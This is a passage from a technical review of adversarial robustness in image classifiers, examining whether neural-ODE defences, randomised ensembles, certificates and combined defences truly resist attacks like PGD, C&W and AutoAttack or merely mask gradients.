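The two terms cancel, so the state rotates without growing or shrinking. Because the equations are linear, the difference between a clean state and a perturbed one follows them too, so it also keeps its size. This rules out growth in the directions that TisODE's steady-state loss can miss.

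The full block applies an activation function to both right-hand sides and adds a small damping term. Huang and colleagues prove that it is stable for every choice of weights, meaning that a small enough change in the input causes only a small change in the output, however long the equation runs. The theorem gives no value for how small the input change must be, so an attacker's budget may exceed that limit. The theorem also assumes positive damping, but Huang and colleagues set the damping to zero in their experiments.

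They tested two networks on CIFAR-10, trained only on clean images. SONet consists of these blocks throughout, while SOBlock is a ten-layer residual network (ResNet) with one such block in place of its first layer. The comparison network is the same ResNet trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable trade-off between accuracy on clean images and robustness. The attack budget was 0.031, or about 8/255.

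| CIFAR-10 network | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | C&W | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Under 20-step PGD, SOBlock beats the adversarially trained network by 17 points, and it is also 15 points more accurate on clean images. That would be a remarkable result for a network trained without adversarial examples. The stability theorem gives no reason to expect it, because the theorem covers only one block and the ordinary layers after that block can still enlarge any perturbation that leaves it. If stability were the cause, SONet should have done better than SOBlock.

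The last two columns show results under other attacks. C&W is limited here to the same budget as PGD. SPSA doesn't use the network's gradients. It makes small random changes to the image and compares the outputs to estimate which way to move. An attack with less information should normally do less damage, and on the TRADES network SPSA does, leaving 66% accuracy compared with 45% under PGD. On SOBlock, SPSA does more damage, leaving 12% accuracy compared with 55% under 1,000-step PGD, so PGD missed adversarial examples that SPSA found.

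### How adaptive steps can hide a gradient

Huang and colleagues attribute the failure of PGD to the solver. Their default solver, DOPRI5, chooses its own step sizes. At each step it computes two estimates of the next state, one more accurate than the other, and divides the difference by a tolerance set in advance to get an error score. If the score is at most 1, it accepts the step. Otherwise it repeats the step with a smaller size. In either case, apart from a safety factor and some limits, the next size to try is

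$$h_{\text{new}} = h \cdot \left(\frac{1}{\text{err}}\right)^{1/5}$$

The steps therefore depend on the image. When an attacker changes the pixels, the error score changes, and the solver may divide the time interval differently. A gradient computed for one set of steps can then poorly predict how the network will respond to the next image. In one of their networks, the end of the first step moved from 0.262 to 0.244 over 1,000 PGD iterations with a tolerance of 0.1, but only from 0.097 to 0.094 with a tolerance of 0.001.

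To test the explanation, they trained networks with different solvers and attacked them with PGD. For this experiment, they put the SOBlock in a larger residual network and also tested an ODENet with an ordinary ODE block.

| Solver | SOBlock, PGD 20 steps | SOBlock, PGD 1,000 steps | ODENet, PGD 20 steps | ODENet, PGD 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, fixed step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fourth-order Runge–Kutta, fixed step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
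| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.1 | 71.20% | 63.20% | 42.69% | 13.14% |
| DOPRI5, tolerance 0.001 | 63.87% | 46.20% | 36.19% | 7.75% |
| Bosh3 (adaptive), tolerance 0.1 | 66.00% | 52.84% | not tested | not tested |
| Heun (adaptive), tolerance 0.1 | 61.16% | 55.84% | not tested | not tested |

Accuracy falls to zero in every network with fixed steps, but every network with adaptive steps keeps some accuracy. This difference has at least two possible causes besides the type of step.

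The solvers also differ in how much computation they do. The fixed solvers used a step size of 1, which crosses the whole time interval at once. DOPRI5 took two to four steps in the cases Huang and colleagues list, with several evaluations of the layers in each. The table therefore compares shallow computations with deeper ones as well as fixed steps with adaptive ones. Testing a fixed solver with many small steps would separate the two effects, as would using a fixed-step copy with the same weights to attack a network trained with DOPRI5. The tolerance results also suggest that something else is involved. If loose tolerances hid the gradient, a tolerance of 0.001 should have exposed most of it, but SOBlock still kept 64% under the shorter attack.

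The other is the loss function. PGD here maximised the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient almost vanishes when a network is very confident. C&W and SPSA used the gap between the network's raw scores for the true label and the highest-scoring wrong label, and that gap still changes at high confidence. C&W computes gradients through the same solver as PGD, yet it fooled SOBlock on every image, so those gradients must contain enough information to find adversarial examples. Running PGD with the score-gap loss would have shown how much of the problem came from cross-entropy. C&W and SPSA results are available only for the networks in the first comparison, so they can't show which solvers mask gradients.

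I think the evidence is strong that SOBlock isn't robust and only moderate that adaptive steps are the main reason.

### What a change of tolerance does to an attack

In *Defending Neural ODE Image Classifiers from Adversarial Attacks with Tolerance Randomization*, Carrara, Caldelli and colleagues provide more direct evidence that the solver matters. They trained ODE networks at a tolerance of 0.001 and ran the original C&W attack at several tolerances, using the same value for the attack and the prediction. On MNIST, the attack succeeded on 99.7% of images at a tolerance of 0.0001 but on only 69.7% at a tolerance of 1. Over the same range, the error rate on clean digits rose from 0.5% to 1.2%.

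This version of C&W doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and a large enough change can turn any digit into another. An adversarial image therefore always exists, and the attack fails only when its search doesn't find one. The search stopped after 100 iterations for each setting it tried, and at the loosest tolerance it failed on 30% of the images. On CIFAR-10 it always succeeded, but the average perturbation was about six times as large at a tolerance of 1 as at 0.0001.

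Robustness also appeared to rise when the network used a different tolerance for prediction than for training, though Carrara and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can easily counter a fixed change by making the same one. They used the effect to build a detector, which classifies each image several times with randomly chosen tolerances and rejects it as adversarial if too few of the results agree. Like random resizing and padding, the detector relies on C&W's adversarial examples being fragile. It also seems to have the same weakness, since an attacker could average gradients over randomly chosen tolerances. Carrara and colleagues tested the detector only against attackers who didn't know about it.

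### Longer integration as a rival explanation

Chu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Neural ODEs via Knowledge Distillation*, reject the masking explanation and credit the integration time $T$, the block's output time. Their main argument is that a neural ODE with $T = 1$, trained in the ordinary way, was no more robust than a ResNet, or even less robust. If adaptive steps were enough to defeat PGD, this network should have looked robust too. Increasing $T$ raised accuracy under attack. With $T = 500$, a CIFAR-10 network with 69.94% clean accuracy had 25.07% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255.

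The argument counts against the claim that adaptive solvers always mask gradients, but it doesn't rule out masking in the networks with long integration times. Both attacks used gradients, and PGD took only 10 steps at a budget of 8/255 and 24 at 20/255. Accuracy fell only from 25.07% to 20.24% between those budgets, which is odd if the attack was working properly.

A longer integration time can itself make the gradient vanish. Take a state that is a single number, with

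$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3$$

States above zero move towards +1 and states below zero move towards −1. Let the classifier read the sign, and let a clean image start at 0.2. The exact solution gives:

| Integration time $T$ | Output for the clean image | Change in output per unit change in the starting value | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.2 |
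| 10 | 1.000 | 0.0000003 | 0.2 |

True robustness is the same in every row because the boundary between the classes stays at zero, but the gradient falls by a factor of several million. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so with exact arithmetic it would still move in the right direction. But in a network with thousands of features, rounding and solver errors can easily overwhelm such a small signal. Longer integration and gradient masking therefore needn't be competing explanations. In this example, an attacker could avoid the problem by computing the attack at $T = 1$, where the gradient is large, and using the resulting image against the network with $T = 10$.

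An earlier paper by Chu and colleagues, from 2020, reported that a neural ODE kept 75.23% accuracy on MNIST under PGD with a budget of 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That budget allows an attacker to turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network has to give all the grey images the same label, which is correct for at most about 11% of them, so its true robust accuracy was no higher than that. The reported figure was at least 64 points too high because the attack was weak.

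The same paper also tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 59.15% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Its clean accuracy, 69.94%, is identical to that of the 2022 network with $T = 500$. If this is the same network, changing the PGD settings alone lowered its robust accuracy from 59% to 25%.

### What carries over to TisODE

An attacker can differentiate through TisODE's fixed Euler steps exactly, as Yan and colleagues did in training, so the step sizes don't distort the gradient. The solver mechanism that Huang and colleagues proposed therefore can't explain TisODE's gains over a CNN.

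Saturation could still affect them. TisODE's steady-state loss encourages states to settle, and when states from a wide region settle at the same point, small changes within that region barely affect the output. A short integration time limits this effect, as in the first row of the example. High confidence could also weaken the gradient if the PGD attack used cross-entropy, as PGD usually does.

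The retests of TisODE so far are discouraging. Besides the 0.4% in their fixed-layer experiment, Kang and colleagues measured 1.82% accuracy on MNIST under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.3, where the original study reported 13.2%. They trained their networks without noise, so the lower figures don't contradict the original ones, but do suggest that the block alone provides very little protection at that budget. Their solver also appears to have been adaptive. If so, an adaptive solver did not stop PGD from working there.

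They also attacked TisODE with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of APGD (a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and Square, which needs no gradients. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, they limited the total distance each image could move to 0.5. A network without an ODE block had 0.00% accuracy under attack, one with a plain ODE block had 1.33%, and one with TisODE had 4.06%. On these networks, the gain from the ODE block survived AutoAttack, but it was only a few percentage points.

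### An ODE layer on an adversarially trained network

In the same CIFAR-100 test, SODEF, Kang and colleagues' defence, kept 79.10%. It is trained to place the features of each image near a stable equilibrium, a state where motion stops and to which nearby states return. Training penalises motion at the starting point, positive diagonal entries in the matrix of derivatives of $f$, and off-diagonal entries that are large compared with the diagonal ones. If the diagonal entries are negative and large enough in magnitude, every small displacement from an equilibrium dies away. The two-feature counterexample to the steady-state argument would violate this condition, because its second feature grew at a rate of +3.

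The guarantee holds only near the equilibria. Kang and colleagues prove that no continuous $f$ can make every point in a continuous region of features a stable equilibrium. The regions that lead to different classes must have boundaries between them, and an attacker only has to push the features across one.

SODEF's robustness depended heavily on integration time. Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 4.87% at $T = 5$, 30.66% at $T = 7$ and 78.80% at $T = 8$. At the longer times, the flow may have had enough time to remove the perturbation, or the gradient may have become too small for the attack to follow. We can't use the Square attack to tell which, because it was weak even against the network without an ODE block, whose accuracy remained at 84.52%.

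Kang and colleagues tested for masking by preparing attacks on a network without an ODE and transferring the images to SODEF, with conflicting results. One CIFAR-10 network had 55.59% accuracy under a direct PGD attack but only 34% under the transferred one, and they name masking as a possible reason. On a simpler version with a linear flow, the direct attack was stronger, with accuracy at 29.2% compared with 43.9% and 51.3% under two transferred attacks. However, this linear flow draws every state towards a single equilibrium, so it has no internal boundary that masking could hide.

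In the experiment closest to a real combination, Kang and colleagues put SODEF on top of a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES. They reported that this raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.69% to 57.76%, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel. The results for the individual attacks were already a warning sign, because Square was the least effective of the four against plain TRADES, leaving 59.12% accuracy, but the most effective against TRADES with SODEF, leaving 62.21%.

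### How a gain of seven points became a small loss

Croce and colleagues retested this combination with transferred attacks on 1,000 images. They generated every perturbation on the plain TRADES network and then ran the network with SODEF on the resulting images.

| Limit on the attack | TRADES alone, AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred AutoAttack | With SODEF, transferred APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
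| 8/255 per pixel | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Total distance of 0.5 | 59.1% | 66.8% | 58.2% |

With the per-pixel budget, SODEF appears to add 7.0 points under transferred AutoAttack but subtract 1.7 under transferred APGD. The two tests use the same weights and differ only in the attack.

The first transfer test was weak because AutoAttack returns the original image unchanged if it fails to fool the network or if the network was already wrong. TRADES resisted the attack on 53.9% of the images, and its clean accuracy implies that it misclassified about another 15% before the attack. Roughly two thirds of the images that reached SODEF were therefore unperturbed. SODEF classifies clean images almost as well as TRADES does, so it was likely to get nearly all of the 53.9% right without having to resist an attack, which made the test much more likely to show a gain than a loss.

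The perturbed images were also a fairly weak test. AutoAttack stops perturbing an image once the predicted label changes, without going on to increase the model's confidence in the wrong label. Many of the images therefore probably lay just beyond the TRADES model's decision boundary, where a slightly different network might still classify them correctly.

For the second test, Croce and colleagues ran APGD for 100 iterations on every image, with three loss functions. They kept even the perturbed images that TRADES classified correctly, and counted an image as broken if SODEF misclassified any of its perturbed versions. The test never uses SODEF's gradients, so it still isn't a full white-box attack on the combination, and a better attack could lower the 52.2% further. The 1.7-point loss is only 17 images, so I wouldn't put much weight on its exact size, but there is no sign of a gain.

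### The same pattern in other added defences

SODEF was one of nine defences in the study. All of them run an iterative computation when they classify an image, either to clean up the input or to adapt the network. Five were added to networks that were already robust. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| What the added defence does | Network alone | Reported with defence | Retested with defence | Change from the network alone (points) |
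|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes features through an ODE (SODEF) | 53.9% | 57.76% | 52.2% | −1.7 |
| Changes the image to raise the loss summed over all labels | 63.0% | 65.70% | 61.0% | −2.0 |
| Changes the image until a detector rates it as clean | 49.3% | 52.65% | 43.8% | −5.5 |
| Changes the image to fit a self-supervised task | 59.4% | 63.83% | 58.4% | −1.0 |
| Changes the image to raise the network's confidence | 66.6% | 79.2% | 66.6% | 0.0 |

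Four defences weakened the underlying network and a fifth made no difference. The other four in the study were added to networks with little or no robustness, and they kept gains of 3.7 to 33.7 points under stronger attacks. In this small sample, then, an added module helped only where the underlying network lacked good adversarial training. The detector-based defence also fits this pattern. It raised accuracy on SVHN from 10.5% to 29.1%, but Croce and colleagues point out that ordinary adversarial training alone can exceed 40% there.

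The defence in the last row resembles the one-number ODE example. It changes each image to raise the network's confidence in the label it already predicts. This makes the loss nearly flat around most images but doesn't move the boundary between labels. Attacks that relied on the network's scores were less effective, but under RayS, an attack that sees only the final label, accuracy was 66.6% with or without the defence. An ODE layer that moves features towards class-specific equilibria could likewise seem more robust than it is.

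### The unresolved TisODE result

Yan and colleagues trained TisODE and the ODENet with FGSM on MNIST and reported 78.9% for TisODE against 12.3% for the ODENet under PGD with a budget of 0.3. This lead is far larger than the gain originally claimed for SODEF. SODEF's failure alone does not justify dismissing the result, because the dataset, solver and training method all differ. TisODE also changes how the network trains, whereas SODEF was added to a network that had already been adversarially trained.

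The same experiment still gives good reason for caution. TisODE scored 66.5% under FGSM attacks with a budget of 0.5. As in the grey-image case, no network can truly keep more than about 11% accuracy at that budget, so most of the 66.5% reflects the weakness of FGSM. This doesn't settle how robust TisODE is at 0.3, where the attacker cannot make all the images identical, but it shows that attacks can perform very badly on this network.

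The simplest check would be to test TisODE on images perturbed to fool the other networks in the comparison. PGD fools the adversarially trained ODENet on 87.7% of the images it had classified correctly, and TisODE on 21.1%. If the images perturbed against ODENet fooled TisODE at a higher rate than 21.1%, that would show that the direct PGD attack was missing adversarial examples. An attacker could also replace cross-entropy with the gap between raw scores, the loss used in the attacks that defeated SONet, and run SPSA, which needs no gradients.

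A more specific attack would target the steady state. The attacker could stop TisODE's Euler solver after three or four steps instead of ten, compute perturbations on that shortened network, and test them on the full one. If the state is still changing at that point, the gradient may be larger, as it was for small $T$ in the example. The 78.9% would be much more convincing if several separately trained networks still reached it under these attacks.

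## Why might gains overlap, add or cancel?

The combined gain from two defences in one network follows no general rule. It depends on which images each module protects, how each changes the perturbations that reach the other, and how much of each gain comes from the attack missing adversarial examples that exist. TisODE's measured gains mostly overlapped with those of the other modules, and adding SODEF to a robust network slightly lowered its accuracy.

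### Saving the same images or different ones

Take 100 images, and suppose an attack fools the plain network on all of them. Module A saves 30 of these images and so does module B. If each module protects the same images in the combined network as it does alone, the result depends only on the overlap:

| Images that B saves | Saved by the pair | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| The same 30 as A | 30 | −30 |
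| 30% of A's images and 30% of the rest | 51 | −9 |
| 30 different images | 60 | 0 |

The middle row is the independent case and matches the error rule, since 70 × 70 / 100 = 49 errors. Real modules probably overlap more than this, even when they work in unrelated ways, because some images are much easier to protect than others. The attack only just succeeds on some images, so almost any improvement stops it. Others are so close to a boundary between labels that neither module helps.

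Even 30 is not guaranteed, because perturbations that failed against each module alone may succeed against the combined network. For example, suppose a network has two features and answers correctly while its score stays above zero, and the clean image scores 1 in every version. The plain network uses only feature 1. Module A halves changes in feature 1 but quadruples changes in feature 2, which the plain network doesn't use. Module B makes the network use feature 2 instead, at half strength. The attacker may change each feature by up to 1.5.

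| Network | Change in score per unit of perturbation | Largest fall in score | Answer under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 (feature 1) | 1.5 | wrong |
| With A | 0.5 (feature 1) | 0.75 | right |
| With B | 0.5 (feature 2) | 0.75 | right |
| With both | 2 (feature 2) | 3 | wrong |

Each module saves the image alone, and the pair loses it. Changes to feature 2 were harmless in both separate tests.

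Evidence that two defences have different weaknesses needs similar caution. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how often adversarial examples made for one defence also fooled another, and found an average of only 21.6% across eight CIFAR-10 defences. But an attack on one defence isn't designed to find perturbations that also fool the second, so low transfer doesn't show that such perturbations are rare. Rathbun and colleagues search for them directly, with an attack that raises the combined loss of all the defences.

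### Contraction through successive layers

The three modules sit one after another, so a perturbation passes through all of them. Let $L_f$ and $L_g$ be the Lipschitz constants of two successive layers, $f$ and $g$, which limit how much each can enlarge a difference. Then

$$\|g(f(x)) - g(f(x'))\| \le L_g \|f(x) - f(x')\| \le L_g L_f \|x - x'\|$$

The constants multiply, so if both layers halve every difference, together they shrink a perturbation to at most a quarter of its original size.

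This can produce more than additive gains. Suppose the classifier tolerates a perturbation of 0.1 with neither layer, 0.2 with either one and 0.4 with both. Each layer alone gains 0.1, while the pair gains 0.3. The example assumes that the layers preserve the classifier's margin, which is the lead of the right label's score over the others. A layer that halves everything also halves the differences between a cat and a dog, so it gains nothing. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* (2019) makes the same point about outputs, where multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the margin but not the robustness.

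It is doubtful that any of the three modules is a contraction in this sense:

- Random resizing doesn't shrink differences in general. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 8/255, linear interpolation gives a larger image in which every pixel is still 8/255 too bright. Interpolation can weaken fine patterns, such as a checkerboard, but an attacker can avoid those. The padding is the same for the clean and attacked images.
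- For the ODE block, Gronwall's bound of $e^{CT}$ is never below 1, so it cannot establish a contraction. The block may still contract in practice, at least in some directions.
- The dot-product denoising filter has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible features, because its output grows with the cube of its input. If every position holds the same single number $x$, the filter returns $x^3$. With the skip connection and a weight of a quarter, the block's output is $x + x^3/4$. At $x = 2$ the output is 4, twice the input, but a small change shared by all positions grows fourfold.

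A block can also undo an earlier contraction. If the first block halves a perturbation and the second triples it in the same direction, the result is 1.5 times the original. But the product of the blocks' constants can far overestimate how much they enlarge a perturbation together. Suppose one block triples changes in feature 1 and halves those in feature 2, and the next does the reverse. The product bound is 9, but the pair enlarges every change by exactly 1.5. The product of separate bounds is therefore not very informative about a network unless the bounds are all small.

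### False gains from masked gradients

Gradient masking can make two modules that add no robustness look as if they reinforce each other. Suppose an attack takes 100 small steps and fools the network once the image's pixels have moved, on average, 30 net steps in the harmful direction. On the plain network every step goes in that direction, for a net 100. Module A reverses the gradient's sign at random 30% of the time, so the attack takes 70 steps forward and 30 back, a net 40, and still succeeds. Module B does the same, independently. With both modules, the sign is reversed 42% of the time, because two reversals cancel, so the attack moves a net 16 steps and fails, although 30 would still fool the network.

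With both modules, the sign is correct if neither reverses it or both do, which happens with probability 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Net progress falls to 16 steps, and the attack fails.

| Network | Net steps out of 100 | Measured accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| With A | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| With B | 40 | 0% | 0% |
| With both | 16 | 100% | 0% |

The measured interaction is +100 points, even though neither module makes any image harder to misclassify. Running the attack for 200 steps would give a net 32 and bring every accuracy back to zero. A large positive interaction is therefore a reason to examine the attack before crediting the combination. A negative interaction is also not evidence that the separate gains are real, because masked gains can overlap too.

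Masking can also hide a real benefit. Suppose module A adds no real robustness but causes the attack to miss 95% of the images, while module B truly protects 20% of them. If the two effects are independent, the attack succeeds against the pair on 5% × 80% = 4% of images. Measured accuracy rises only from 95% with A alone to 96% with both, so a designer relying on this test would discard B. Under a perfect attack, however, A alone would score 0% and the pair 20%.

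### Can a random choice beat a fixed one?

Theorists disagree about whether randomisation can help against an optimal attacker, who knows the probability of each random choice but not its outcome. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) notes that without an attacker, randomisation cannot lower the best achievable error.

With an attacker, there can be. Suppose two classifiers both label an image correctly, but brightening the image fools the first and darkening it fools the second. Either one used alone fails on this image. If the defender flips a coin after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, the attack works only half the time. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this a matching penny configuration, after a game in which one player wins if two coins match. They prove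 that

adversarial risk of the random choice = average adversarial risk of the classifiers − average matching penny gap

Adversarial risk is the expected error under the best possible attack. Choosing a classifier at random can have a lower adversarial risk than the classifiers have on average. For each image, the gap is the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that a single perturbation can fool at once. If a coin flip picks between two classifiers that can each be fooled, but not by the same perturbation, the gap is 1 − ½ = ½. In one example, every linear classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 1/3, but choosing between two of them with equal odds has a risk of 1/4.

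Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when a choice between two classifiers helps. Let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be their adversarial risks, and let $p$ be the share of images on which the attacker can fool either one but not both with the same perturbation. Randomising beats the better classifier only if

$$p > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

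and the best choice is then a fair coin, with a risk of $\frac{1}{2}(\eta_1 + \eta_2 - p)$. Suppose the classifiers fail on 60 and 50 images out of 100. If $p$ covers 30 images, the coin flip lowers the failures to 40. If it covers only 8, the coin flip gives 51, and the defender should use the second classifier every time.

This explains fairly well why random resizing did so little. Each resizing pattern, followed by the network, is one classifier in the mixture. The averaged attack by Athalye and colleagues fooled nearly all of these classifiers with a single perturbation, so the matching penny gap was close to zero.

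Choosing at random among separately trained networks has done better. On CIFAR-10, Dbouk and Shanbhag trained four or five networks in sequence against attacks on the mixture, then ran only one, chosen at random, for each prediction. Across three architectures, robust accuracy was 3.4 to 5.4 points higher than with a single adversarially trained network. Choosing among networks that differed only in their random starting weights already gained 2.7 to 3.8 points.

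#### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that any deterministic classifier can be outperformed by some random mixture. To build the mixture, they find the classifier that responds best to the optimal attack on the original, and use it a small part of the time. In their illustration with a handful of points, the attacker succeeds 8 times against the original classifier, 7 after adversarial training, and 6.5 on average against the mixture.

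Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomised classifier with two labels, there is a deterministic one at least as robust. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier outputs 1 on input $x$. For any threshold $\alpha$, define a deterministic classifier that outputs 1 whenever $h(x) > \alpha$. The average adversarial risk of these classifiers over all thresholds between 0 and 1 is no higher than the risk of the randomised classifier, so at least one of them is at least as robust.

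For a coin flip between two classifiers, only two such rules exist. One outputs "1" if both classifiers do, and the other outputs "1" if either does. In the example with linear classifiers, the risks of these two rules average 1/4, so at least one has a risk of 1/4 or less. That rule is not linear, so it wasn't among the original options.

The theorems are compatible because their conditions differ:

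| | Pinot and colleagues | Gnecco Heredia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two | Two |
| Attacker | Pays a penalty for each image changed, or for the distance moved | Pays nothing within the budget |
| Claim | Some mixture beats any given deterministic classifier | Some deterministic classifier matches any given mixture |
| Main limitation | Doesn't hold in general without the penalty | The matching classifier may be more complex than the originals |

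The first result depends on the penalty. Pinot and colleagues give an example with two bell curves in which a deterministic classifier is already a stable best choice if there is no penalty on attacking. Robust accuracy at a fixed budget includes no such penalty, so the first theorem doesn't guarantee a gain on that measure. The second theorem shows that a good deterministic classifier exists, but training may not find it.

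Their experiment is weaker support than the theorem. Pinot and colleagues reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD for a mixture of two networks, against 42% for adversarial training alone. They computed the average gradient exactly, but it can still mislead the attack. If brightening an image fools one classifier and darkening it fools the other, the two gradients can cancel and the attack doesn't move, even though moving fully in either direction would succeed half the time. Dbouk and Shanbhag report in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that two groups, including their own, later broke the defence.

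#### More than two labels

The second theorem fails on the digit datasets, which have ten labels. Suppose three equally likely images have different labels, and an attacker can move each one a limited total distance. Any two can be moved to a common point, but all three cannot. A deterministic classifier must give each common point one label, so it can protect only one image, which gives a risk of 2/3. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels at each common point with equal odds. It then classifies each image correctly half the time, so the risk is 1/2.

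When the attack is limited per pixel, the attacker can reach a box around each image. Three boxes always share a point if every two of them overlap, so the effect needs a ring of at least five images, with each box overlapping only its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier protects at most two of the five images, while random choice again protects each one half the time.

*Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) uses graph theory to study such cases for discrete data, and concludes that randomness can play a crucial role when there are many labels. Randomness could therefore help on digits, but this result gives no reason to expect a benefit from resizing in particular. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) shows that a designer can often remove the randomness by fixing enough random draws in advance.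 With high probability, the resulting deterministic classifier has an adversarial loss close to that of the randomised original.

### What certificates guarantee

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within some limit changes the network's answer. It holds for any attack within that limit, whereas accuracy measured against a weak attack can overstate robustness.

Randomised smoothing produces certificates for almost any network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common answer. If the network gives the right label on a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, with $p$ above one half, then no perturbation shorter than

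$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the smoothed answer. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, distance is the total over all pixels, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The worst case is a straight boundary. An image at distance $R$ from such a boundary stays on the right side with probability $\Phi(R/\sigma)$, and no other shape of boundary with the same $p$ puts the danger closer. In practice, the designer estimates $p$ from a sample and uses a cautious lower estimate.

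The proof works because the clean and attacked images are close enough that adding Gaussian noise to either could produce the same noisy image. The network's outputs on the two therefore cannot differ much on average. Random resizing gives no such protection, because the perturbation can normally still be detected in the resized image. The network may therefore respond differently to the clean and attacked images under every resizing pattern.

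Smoothing can also be combined with other defences, because its guarantee holds for any network. If an ODE block or a denoising filter raises $p$, it also raises the certified distance, and masked gradients cannot affect the result. On SVHN, Yan and colleagues tested noise with a standard deviation of 35/255. For an image that the network gets right on 90% of noisy copies, the formula gives a distance of 0.18, and at 95% it gives 0.23. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in an SVHN image, these distances guarantee per-pixel budgets of only about 0.8/255 and 1/255, well below the 3/255 and 5/255 used in the PGD attacks.

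A designer can also apply several certificates to one smoothed network and keep the largest certified distance, since each certificate is valid on its own. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) finds that this adds almost no computation, because all the certificates can use the same noisy predictions.

#### Certificates for several networks

When several certified networks answer together, the gain depends on the voting rule. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) studies ensembles that answer only if all members agree. One certified member is enough to rule out a wrong answer under this rule, whereas a majority vote needs certificates for more than half the members. Suppose two networks are each certified on 30 images out of 100. If they must agree, the pair can rule out a wrong label on 30 to 60 images, depending on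 the overlap. But a right answer is guaranteed only where both are certified, which is at most 30 images and possibly none. Where only one is certified, an attacker may still be able to force the pair to refuse to answer.

Averaging the scores can help when the networks are sensitive to different changes. Suppose two networks each have a margin of 1. Increasing the first feature by one unit raises both margins by 1, while increasing the second raises one margin by 3 and lowers the other by 3. Each network alone tolerates changes of up to 0.25 in both features at once. In the average, the effects of the second feature cancel, so the pair tolerates changes of up to 1. If the second network's scores are ten times as large, it dominates the average and the pair tolerates only 0.29. *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble* describes a way to weight the models that encourages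 such cancellation, and notes that equal weights don't guarantee it when there are few models to choose from.

Averaging networks is safer when they share a Lipschitz bound. *Boosting Certified $\ell_\infty$ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) proves that a weighted average of networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 keeps that constant. Each score then changes by no more than the largest pixel change, so the prediction is certified against pixel changes of up to half the margin. If two networks have margins of 0.4 and 0.1 over the same rival label, their equal average has a margin of 0.25. Its certified radius is 0.125, between the weaker network's 0.05 and the stronger network's 0.2. Dbouk and Shanbhag point out that without a shared bound, an ensemble that averages scores can be less robust than every one of its members. This cannot happen when the defender picks one member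 at random.

Combining networks whose certificates are each valid can produce an invalid certificate. A cascade uses the first network's answer if it is certified, and otherwise uses the second network. Suppose the first network certifies a digit as "3". After a perturbation within the certified budget, it will still output "3", but it may no longer certify that answer. The cascade then uses the second network, which may certify "8". *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (2022) shows that the certification procedure for such cascades is unsound for this kind of reason.

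## What have tests of other combined defences shown?

Attacks designed for a whole combination have usually beaten it, even when its designers chose the parts to cover each other's weaknesses. Some combinations forced attackers to make larger changes to the image. The combinations that kept substantial accuracy under strong attacks had adversarial training as a component, but some of them did worse than adversarial training alone.

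### How large a change the attacker needs

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether several weak defences make a strong one. They tested three combinations against an attacker who knew every part. Instead of fixing a budget and counting correct answers, they searched for the smallest change that would fool each system and reported its average size, or distortion:

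$$d(x, x') = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$$

Pixel values range from 0 to 1. A defence helps if it increases the distortion an attacker needs. Unlike accuracy, distortion isn't capped at 100%, so it is a better measure of whether gains add up. On either measure, a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. Each average comes from at most 100 test images.

Feature squeezing, one of the combinations, makes two simplified copies of the image. It rounds each pixel in one copy to a few brightness levels. It applies a median filter to the other, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in its neighbourhood. The designers paired the two methods because rounding removes small changes to many pixels and the filter removes large changes to a few. The network classifies the original and both copies, and the system rejects the image if the outputs differ too much.

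The system measures the difference by adding up the gaps between the probabilities for each label. Suppose the network gives "3" a probability of 90% on the original digit and 60% on the smoothed copy, and gives "8" the remainder each time. The difference is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is above the MNIST threshold of 0.3076, so the system rejects the image. In the designers' tests with FGSM and another standard attack, half the images were adversarial, and the detector classified 99.74% of all the images correctly.

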